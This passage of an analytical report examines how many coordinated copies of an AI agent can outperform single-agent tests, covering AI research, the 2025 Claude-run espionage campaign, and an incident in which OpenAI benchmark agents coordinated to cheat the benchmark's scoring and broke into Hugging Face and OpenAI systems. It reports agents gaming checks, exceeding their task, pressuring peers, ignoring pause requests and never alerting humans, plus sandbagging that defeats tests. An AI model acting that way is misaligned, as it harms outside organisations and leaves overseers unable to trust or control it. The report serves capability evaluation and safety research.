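| Slower than research labour but faster than technology as a whole | Progress still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

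This weakens Forethought's inference without reversing it. If algorithms had improved more slowly than research effort grew, there would be no explosion in Trammell's model either, but if they improved faster, an explosion is possible but not assured. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers, not of ways to use them, has usually held technology back. Historical data therefore come mostly from a period when the limit on ways to use researchers didn't matter, so they provide little evidence of where that limit is.

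Trammell proposes an experiment to find the group size beyond which additional agents would mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with better scaffolds would show how much that size changes. The period needs to be fixed because progress on any problem slows as the easy improvements run out. If some groups worked longer, it would be hard to separate that slowdown from the inefficiency of working in parallel.

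The result would also depend on how the researchers divided the chips. If each agent had its own chips, the experiment would mostly measure coordination. If all the groups had the same number of chips, it would be closer to the situation Forethought describes, in which more copies share a fixed supply. METR warns that agents may find good solutions to "toy" problems and still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use, so success on a small problem may not carry over.

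### Whether gains from parallel agents flatten early

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam argues from the available experiments that more agents solve many problems faster but do much less to help a group solve harder ones. The gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam plots the measured gains against those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, scaling each curve so that its gain from one to ten agents equals one. When the curves are extended to a billion agents, the measured ones end up orders of magnitude below the assumed ones.

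The controlled experiments described earlier support Naam's view for small groups. In many of them, performance peaked or levelled off below ten agents. But extending such curves to a billion agents is harder to justify, and benchmark scores are poorly suited to it because they can't go above 100%.

Suppose n agents work n^0.4 times as fast as one, and every group has the same time to attempt each problem on a benchmark. If every problem has the same constant chance of being solved per unit of work, and one agent solves 39% of them, then ten agents solve 71% and a hundred solve 96%. In Naam's unit, which is the gain from using ten agents instead of one, the score can never rise more than about 1.9 units above a single agent's, but the speed of a billion agents is about 2,600 units above that of one. A benchmark curve that flattens early is therefore compatible with the λ that the pessimistic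 commenter suggested, and even with higher values.

Many of the experiments also split a small token budget among the agents, which a company running a million copies would have no reason to do. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had no such limit, but it didn't include smaller groups for comparison, so it doesn't provide a point on Naam's curve.

Naam's pessimism is easier to defend when only the best research idea counts. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2, and the best of a billion is only about 6. But a developer can often combine improvements, for example by using cleaner data and a faster training method in the same model. The gain then grows with the number of different good ideas, so it depends mainly on how soon the copies start repeating themselves.

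Naam concedes that the experimental data is limited and that the diminishing returns may change. His argument is also about copies of today's models. It gives a good reason not to assume that a million copies will make repeated breakthroughs, but the curves don't extend far enough to show that they won't.

### Experiments and company records

Direct evidence from AI research is scarce. In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine parallel Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings on a forum and tried again. gentic.news reports that they closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents used more than 800 hours of computing and cost about $18,000.

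If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents worked about ten times as many hours. The result shows that a small group of agents can do useful research at a modest price. It doesn't measure λ, which would require comparing nine agents with one, or with ninety. One agent could have worked the same 800 hours in about five weeks.

The companies' own records cover far more agents but are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the company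 notes that its supply of chips had grown significantly too.

According to Naam, OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Neither number appears in the text of OpenAI's report, so Naam probably took them from its charts. The first is plausible because a 124-fold increase is almost exactly seven doublings, and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds about that pace in OpenAI's recent spending. It would also mean that the median researcher started the year spending around $5 a day, which fits OpenAI's description of modest use.

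If the 124-fold rise in agent use is treated as a 124-fold rise in labour, the comparison implies an exponent of about 0.1, since 124^0.1 is roughly 1.6. But agent use started near zero, and people were already supplying labour. If an hour of agent time counts as an hour of human work, total labour rose only from about 1 to 4.1 units per person, and the exponent is about a third. Neither figure is a proper estimate of λ, because the extra chips may account for some of the extra experiments, and agents may have made each experiment more informative, which a count of experiments would not measure.

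Agents at OpenAI were also far from replacing researchers. They spent only a tiny share of their tokens on high-level planning. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These copies were therefore mostly extra assistants, and their number is a poor guide to what the same number of independent researchers would add.

At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have at least doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain. In a survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was fourfold, but METR advises great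 caution with such self-reports. A controlled comparison of researchers with and without AI would be better evidence, but METR considers it very difficult to do accurately.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, but researchers moved so much other work onto the chips that the total barely changed. They evidently had more experiments than chips to run them on. In that situation, additional copies of a model that propose more experiments mostly lengthen the queue, but copies that choose better experiments can still speed up the research. Models are getting better at choosing. According to gentic.news, when Anthropic compared proposals for the next step in a research session, its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and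 64% in April 2026.

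## Large-scale computer intrusion

In computer intrusion, unlike in mathematics or AI research, defenders are trying to stop the work, and a failed attempt can alert them. Most of the published evidence on what groups of copies add here comes from an experiment at Anthropic, an espionage campaign, and an incident during testing at OpenAI. Only the experiment compared coordinated agents with agents working alone.

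### Which parts of a campaign divide well

Searching code for weaknesses is easy to divide, because agents can read different files of a large program at the same time. Attacking many organisations is even easier to divide, since agents working on one target need nothing from those working on another. Agents can also split up the sorting of stolen data.

Most of the work on a single target has to happen in order. Intruders can't explore a network before they are inside it, or copy data before they have found it, so every target has its own critical path.

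Sharing results matters most when an intrusion requires several steps in order. Suppose there are three steps, and each try at a step takes four hours and has a 1% chance of working. The table compares three ways to use up to 3,000 tries.

| Set-up | Chance of completing all three steps | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate agents with three tries each | 0.1% | 12 hours |
| 1,000 agents that share every success | Over 99.9% | 12 hours |
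| One agent that keeps its progress | Over 99.9% | 50 days on average |

Suppose an intrusion takes three steps and an agent has a 1% chance of succeeding at each. An agent working separately has to complete all three in the same run, which happens once in a million runs. If a thousand agents share their progress, about ten succeed at each step, and all thousand start the next step from there. The group would finish on the first day. A single persistent agent also keeps its progress and would eventually finish, but a defender who noticed the attack in the second week would probably stop it first.

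The example overstates the large group's advantage, because it assumes that copies don't repeat one another's failed ideas and that failures have no consequences. It still shows that sharing can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success when the alternative is separate copies, but mostly saves time when the alternative is one agent that can work for long enough.

### Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities

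In experiments it published in August 2026, Anthropic told 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent then decided whether each finding was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code, which is how it scans open-source software in its own security work.

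| | Independent agents | Swarm of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Vulnerabilities per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |

The swarm found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token as the independent agents, but Anthropic had told those agents to concentrate on each project's core code, while the swarm could look anywhere. About half of the swarm's findings came from outside the core. Counting only the findings inside it, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

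Half of the 266 findings in 27 million tokens is about 4.9 per million, still higher than the independent agents' rate of 3.2. But that rate is based on only 21 findings, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere between about 2 and 5 per million.

The different search areas make the swarm look better overall. Its agents could leave unpromising code and go where flaws were easy to find, while an independent agent had to search its assigned part even if it contained few flaws. An agent working alone could have had the same freedom, so that part of the advantage doesn't require a group. The core-only figure makes the swarm look worse, because it counts all 27 million of the swarm's tokens, including those used outside the core. Anthropic did not publish how the tokens were divided, so the true effect of coordination could be larger or smaller than either figure.

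A fairer test would let 45 agents search anywhere without a forum. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so many of them might search the same easy files. The forum might then help mainly by spreading the agents out.

Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. However, the independent agents add much less to the swarm's results than the swarm adds to theirs. The 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found, so running those agents after the swarm would have added just nine to its 266.

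The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities the swarm missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the swarm had already found 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, or 57%. If its roughly 133 findings in the core code were also 57% of the total, that code had about 230 vulnerabilities. The real number is probably higher, because two searches by the same model tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. The swarm also kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that it was not close to running out.

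The results depended heavily on the model. A swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, less than a sixth of the Mythos Preview total.

During the run, agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated searching, but this experiment doesn't show that it did. The task also made coordination easy, because one agent missing a flaw didn't harm the other agents' work.

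In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that working in groups probably helps more in real attacks than this experiment suggests. An independent agent can find a flaw in one piece of code, but an attack may have to combine several flaws from different places. If one agent tells another what to look for, the group may see connections that neither would have made alone. Many agents can also do more before defenders respond. Anderson gives no measurements to support this argument.

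### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes was backed by the Chinese state was using Claude to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group ran instances of Claude as orchestrators and subagents, with a separate context for each target.

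Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions, such as moving from the search for weaknesses to exploiting them. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, far faster than a person could work.

The remaining human work limits how far such a campaign can grow. If people still do 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can handle at most five to ten times as many intrusions as they could without AI, however many copies they run. Some stages needed much less human attention. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one person could supervise about 25 intrusions at once.

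Attacking many targets raises the chance of breaking into at least one, even if the agents never exchange anything. If "a handful" means five, the attackers had a one-in-six chance with each target, and 30 such targets would give them a 99.6% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts at one task bring the same gain, but with separate organisations, an alarm at one doesn't necessarily warn the others. The gain is only useful to attackers who don't much mind which organisation they get into, so it would be of little use to spies who need documents from one particular ministry.

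All the copies ran on Anthropic's service, so they shared a point of failure. After the company noticed the campaign, it spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. Attackers who run an open model on their own computers don't depend on a provider that can ban them.

Claude also made errors that the attackers had to catch. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. More copies produce more such reports to check, and testing a login on a real system may alert the defender. Mathematicians don't face that risk when they run a proof checker.

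Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention, but didn't compare the group of instances with a single one. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, publicly available security tools and put most of their own engineering into connecting those tools to Claude. This suggests that the copies mainly let a small staff do the work of a much larger one.

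### What British officials have observed

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks.

For much of 2026, that was mostly a forecast. Software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Its explanation, summarised in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), was that attackers had combined software originally designed for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models, or with access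 bought from illegal resellers. This made them faster and more persistent, and let them attack on a larger scale at lower cost.

The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Of the three senses of "more" set out at the start, only two apply here, because the attackers worked faster and attacked more organisations but did not complete intrusions that had previously been impossible. Even so, the agency warned that organisations that neglect basic security now have less margin for error. A weakness that an attacker might once have overlooked for months is more dangerous when agents can check for it continuously.

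These observations don't set an upper limit on what a large group could do, because they describe typical attackers using cheap models and leave out attacks that nobody has noticed. The NCSC's language also became stronger within a week or so. In early December it said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of the leading models had changed the risk to all organisations.

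### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of agents far larger than the one Anthropic had studied formed by accident. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

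Most of the participating agents had failed when working alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents were looking for a general way to make the benchmark's scoring program accept answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

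Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 60 per agent. Roughly half of the messages shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5% explicitly coordinated work, such as by claiming a task or asking others to wait.

Several agents became coordinators without being appointed. The agent that started the message board was running low on budget when another agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second began handing out work. METR estimates that this second agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% at first to about 5% by 11 July, as others took over much of the organising. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back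 to this coordinator.

The group therefore started as a forum and developed a partial hierarchy. Anthropic's game-building swarms did not manage this well, even with a designated CEO. One reason may be that OpenAI's agents joined over several days and found teams already at work, while the game-building agents could all start at once. It may also have helped that the agents were copies. METR noticed that agents seemed to understand very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were running the same or similar models on similar tasks.

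As the group grew, reading everything took more work. By the evening of 9 July, the full list of entries had reached 14 megabytes, which is probably several million tokens and far too much for one agent to keep reading. Some agents set up personal mailboxes so that others could reach them without adding to the main list, and the idea spread. Agents also developed ways to reserve shared resources and veto one another's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

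**Spreading discoveries.** The attack on Hugging Face advanced through a few discoveries, each made by a single agent. One agent made the first useful discovery on the morning of 10 July and gained limited access to the company's data about 19 hours later. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents switched to building on it. About 11 hours after the initial access, a third agent gained control of a server.

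Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. This resembles the three-step example above, in which one success lets every agent move to the next step. The steps still had to happen in order, and METR's account can't show how much longer they would have taken with 50 agents instead of hundreds.

METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments were impossible for a single agent because they were likely to end its run or ruin its task. An agent's run also normally ends when it submits its answer, so it can't learn from what happens next. In a group, one agent can run the experiment and the others can use the result.

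Coordinators had recruiters look for volunteers with little budget left or little hope of passing. Some recruiters applied pressure, and one told a hesitant agent that the information would save hundreds of others. The agent apparently agreed.

A group can do this, but a single agent could not, even with unlimited extra time. Two agents are enough, because one can take the risk and the other can learn from it. A larger group mainly adds more agents that can take risks.

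OpenAI similarly concluded that pooling work and computing power took the agents "well beyond" what any one of them might have achieved. But neither investigation tested a single agent with the group's whole computing budget, so the effect of coordination can't be separated from the effect of extra computing. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

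The main coordinator complained in its reasoning about "too many duplicate efforts". Agents overwrote one another's files, and some ignored requests to pause. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected, but waited only about 40 seconds. One agent's automatic updates kept blocking a queue that others needed.

Conflict among the agents could have been much worse if their goals had been incompatible. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave three instances of the same model access to one system and told each to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. Instances of every model tested began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. The ExploitGym agents had different tasks, but nearly all faced the same obstacle, which gave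 them a reason to cooperate.

The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the program would also check how they got them. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version did not include, and OpenAI says that this did not improve their scores.

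A thousand extra copies didn't correct this mistake, because they relied on the same paper and drew the same conclusion. The failure is weaker evidence of how far the group could have got towards a real goal. Many agents, including all the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. METR suspects that something outside the group ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply, but this doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators, because so many other agents stopped too.

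The agents also influenced what others in the group were willing to do. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some continued because others were already doing it. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a veto stopped one agent from emailing a dataset's owner. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did.

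Anderson points out that agents probably could find the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been easier to persuade than a typical agent. Testers still can't infer a group's willingness to cause harm from how one agent behaves in isolation, and OpenAI's experience shows that they can't assume their agents are isolated.

### How reliable the account of the incident is

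Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. The Sol agents missed data, invented some findings and often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR warns that the Sol agents may have made the group's work seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was. This is an important weakness because the judgement about milestones depends on how impressive the work was.

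The records were nearly complete for the main message board. METR believes the records captured a little over 90% of the relevant activity, although about 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that agents had falsified. Most actions had no recorded times, so METR had to estimate them. In a test against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but some estimates could be off by hours.

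METR's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all its data came from the last week of that period. Agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The investigators acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some decisions about the text.

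The biggest gap in the evidence is that METR couldn't test whether one agent with more time, or a group of ten, would have reached the same milestones. OpenAI had restricted access to the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so METR couldn't run it again.

### Gains from scale and gains from coordination

Covering more targets is mostly a gain from scale. Attacking thirty organisations or searching thousands of files takes many instances, but they need little contact beyond agreeing on which targets each will cover. The espionage campaign and the attacks that the NCSC describes fit this pattern, and so does much of the swarm's lead in Anthropic's experiment. A developer can estimate these gains by testing one agent, provided that the tests measure low success rates accurately and account for how many targets an attacker could try.

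Coordination matters more when one discovery makes the next one possible. It preserves a rare success after the agent that achieved it stops, and it lets agents learn from experiments that stopped other agents. Tests of separate agents miss both effects, however many agents the testers run. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that these effects occur outside planned experiments, but it doesn't show how large they are.

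The effects of a better model can easily be mistaken for those of better coordination. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses ordinary attackers were exploiting in November, whereas OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown flaws in July. Those agents were also running a much stronger model than most criminals have, with fewer safeguards, and single agents made the crucial discoveries. Coordination explains how those discoveries reached hundreds of agents within hours, but it may not explain why an agent could make them.

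## How tests of one instance can understate what many can do

A developer may wrongly conclude that a model can't do a dangerous task because one agent failed it in a test. The agent may have had too few attempts or too small a token budget. It had only one context to work in and no results from other copies to build on. The final score may also have hidden a few successful attempts by averaging them with the failures.

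### What a run of failures rules out

As with pass@k, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate of one attempt. To find the highest success rate that n failures leave open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails all 20 attempts could therefore still have a success rate of up to 13.9%. The last column of the table shows what 1,000 separate copies could do at the highest rate consistent with the test result.

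| Failed attempts | Highest success rate left open | Chance that at least one of 1,000 copies succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 13.9% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, the test still cannot rule out a 95% chance that the next n attempts include a success. That is the worst case, and the true success rate may be zero. To show that N separate copies, trying once each, have at most a 1% chance of any success, a tester needs about 300 × N failures in a row. Few testers could run that many attempts on tasks that take hours. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows that testers can sometimes forecast rare harmful answers at a much larger scale than they test.

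### Rare successes in an average score

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark score as the mean of the agent's success probabilities across tasks. The same low score can therefore come from an agent that occasionally succeeds on many tasks or from one that always succeeds on a few and never on the rest.

Some scoring rules are designed to exclude rare successes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran each task five times and counted it as within a model's reach only if at least two runs solved it. This is a sensible way to compare models because it excludes lucky successes. But a task with a 1% success rate would meet this standard only about once in a thousand evaluations, while at least one of a thousand copies would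 almost certainly solve it.

### Runs that end too early

The same study shows how much a small token budget can understate a model's ability. On FrontierMath, increasing the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the share of problems solved by about 12 percentage points on average. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the effect depends on the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

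Agents also give up before their budget runs out. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) studied agents that try to exploit known software flaws. When software prompted agents to continue after they had stopped, they made further progress, although the gains faded over time. When an agent summarised its work to free up context, it sometimes recorded an unproven belief that a step was impossible. Agents that restarted from such a summary tended to stop sooner.

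A mistaken belief in a summary can spread to every copy in a group that shares its notes, but a fresh copy that never reads the summary doesn't inherit it.

### Progress that copies can share

Testing agents separately most understates what they can do together when copies can build on each other's successes, as in the three-step intrusion described earlier. Suppose a task has six stages, and an agent passes each with probability 0.1. An agent completes all six in one run with probability 0.1^6, or one in a million. If 600 agents each make one run, the chance that any of them finishes is about 0.0006.

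Now suppose that copies make 100 attempts at each stage, and that any success becomes the starting point for the next. The chance of completing all six stages is

(1 − 0.9^100)^6 ≈ 0.9998

Running copies separately takes about as much work as having them share their progress. Most separate runs end at the first stage, so 600 runs involve about 667 attempts at single stages, compared with 600 attempts when copies share progress.

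This calculation assumes that copies recognise when they have succeeded, that another copy can resume from a completed stage, and that attempts are independent.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse the general case, with k stages, a success rate of p at each, and B attempts at single stages in total. When the chance of finishing is small, it is approximately

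B × p^k if a failure erases all progress, and

(Bp)^k / k! if the agents keep their progress.

In the first case, the k successes must be consecutive, so the streak can start in only about B places. In the second, the successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, which gives about B^k / k! combinations.

The same test can therefore support very different claims. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two Gemini models on a four-stage task, and each model failed all ten attempts at every stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate what those failures would imply about a longer campaign if the test stages were as hard as the real ones. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of finishing would be at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only up to 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

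Keeping progress between attempts makes a bigger difference as the number of attempts grows. To show that the chance of finishing a four-stage task over a million attempts is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need to see about 1,200 failures if agents lose their progress after each attempt, and about 16 million if they keep it.

Testing stage by stage can also underestimate an agent that finds another route to the answer. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, used stage-by-stage tests to estimate success rates on ten tasks, then measured how often agents solved the whole tasks. The estimates were accurate when an agent had to complete every stage in order, but consistently too low when any correct final answer counted. In the latter case, the true rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval on seven of the ten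 tasks.

They found a worse bias in a method where an expert chooses among the model's suggestions at each step. Each step at least halves the estimated success rate, even if the expert always takes the model's first suggestion. On a six-step task, a model that needs no help would get an estimate of at most 1.6%.

### One patient instance

A single instance can keep its progress too. In the six-stage example, an instance that retries each stage until it succeeds needs 60 attempts on average and has a 98% chance of finishing within 120. It uses about a tenth as much computing as the group, which makes all 100 attempts at a stage even if several succeed. The jump from 0.0006 to 0.9998 therefore comes from keeping progress, not from having many copies. An evaluator could have found this ability by letting one instance keep retrying.

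A group of copies is still faster than a single instance that keeps retrying. If each attempt takes four hours, the single instance needs ten days on average, while 100 copies need one day. A group can also handle a stage that depends on facts scattered across more text than one context can hold. Its members can specialise, as the agents in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities did, although one instance could take on the same roles in turn. Retrying doesn't help if an attempt ends the agent's run, because then only another copy can use the result.

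Real instances are not always as persistent as the one in the example. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs with the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the ten short runs solved 61% and the long run solved 42%. On FrontierMath, the averages were close, at 65% for the short runs and 63% for the long run, and three of the newest models did better with one long run. The FrontierMath comparison used only 12 problems, so chance could explain these differences.

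Long runs often stall. When models got no feedback on their answers, 92% to 100% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) suggests that more computing may not help the strongest models when they are stuck. Its measure of the benefit from extra computing fell from 0.131 for the weakest of six models to 0.010 for GPT-5.6 and 0.007 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two statistically indistinguishable from zero. The benefit from new information fell much less, to 0.064.

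A stuck agent may gain more from another copy's discovery than from a larger budget. But a copy that has read the same material may well be stuck at the same point.

### When a failed test is good evidence

The group's near-certain success in the six-stage example depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes only one of them.

| Change to the example | Chance that the group finishes |
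|---|---|
| No change | 99.98% |
| The model has no chance at one stage | 0 |
| Copies can't recognise a success, so they pass on a random result | 1 in a million |
| A check accepts every right result and 1% of wrong ones | 60% |
| At each stage, there is a 50% chance that all copies share a fatal mistake | 1.6% |
| Each attempt has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ends the project | 0.7% |

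If a model has no chance of completing one stage of a task, one instance's failure correctly predicts that a group will fail too. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports something close to this in agents whose job was to train other models. Extra tokens helped the agents refine their approach, but did not lead them to a better strategy when a harder task required one. On a benchmark of school mathematics, the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. A few failures can't show that a stage is impossible, so the tester needs some other reason to think so, such as knowing that the stage requires a secret the model has no way to obtain.

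Running many copies helps less if the group can't tell which results are right. About ten of the 100 results at each of the six stages are right, so a group that chooses at random is right 10% of the time at each stage. Its chance of getting all six right is one in a million, the same as a single copy's. Even a fairly good check lets through enough wrong results to spoil the work about 40% of the time.

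Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they amount to fewer independent attempts than their number suggests. This makes one instance's failure better evidence about the rest. Even so, the group's 1.6% chance in the table's example is thousands of times the chance of a single unbroken run.

A shared cause can also make a task easier than separate tests of its stages suggest. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a case where one hidden condition decides every attempt. Suppose one computer system in ten is badly configured, and an agent can pass both stages of an attack on those systems but neither stage on the others. Tests of each stage on fresh systems would show a 10% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both stages, but the true chance is 10%.

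A group needs about 167 days to finish 1,000 four-hour stages that must be done in order, however many copies it has. If the result is useful only within three months, the group will fail just as one instance would.

Laboratory tests usually let an agent fail without consequences, so they can overstate what it could do against a defender. If each attempt has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, the group in the table has to make 500 attempts over the first five stages without triggering one. A patient instance that tries once, waits and tries again has a 56% chance of finishing, because it makes far fewer attempts. A group could be equally careful, but it would lose most of its speed. Attacking all at once gets around the alarms in a one-step break-in, but it helps less here because six stages in a row give a defender time to act.

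### Whether a test can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't set an upper limit on its abilities. They point to a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. With a better scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

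The formula for zero successes sets an upper limit only for the set-up that the evaluators tested. For GPT-4 Turbo, it would have given a limit that was accurate in the original scaffold but misleading in Naptime's. A limit from tests of one copy could likewise mislead if a new scaffold lets copies share results.

Any limit on a model's abilities inferred from failed tests assumes that the model was trying. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability, so a safety case that relies only on observed behaviour has to assume that the model cooperated. More failed attempts don't help if the model is failing on purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

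Testing a small group leaves a similar gap. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a group of agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. If N_ref agents succeed with probability p_ref, then N agents succeed with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)

where β measures how much collaboration helps. The group grows if its successes add agents faster than shutdowns and exhausted budgets remove them. In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, a group needs 20% to grow, and β is 0.035. A group of 16 therefore shrinks, while one with more than about 463 agents grows, although no individual agent has become more capable. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI's published tests of groups on security-related tasks stop at 16 agents, far below the 10,000 in its Navier–Stokes run.

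The numbers are invented, and the threshold is extremely sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this task. Halving β raises the threshold from 463 agents to about 13,400. The model also assumes that each agent is equally likely to be shut down whatever the group's size. If larger groups are easier to detect, a group might never reach a size at which it can grow.

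## Designing capability tests for large groups of copies

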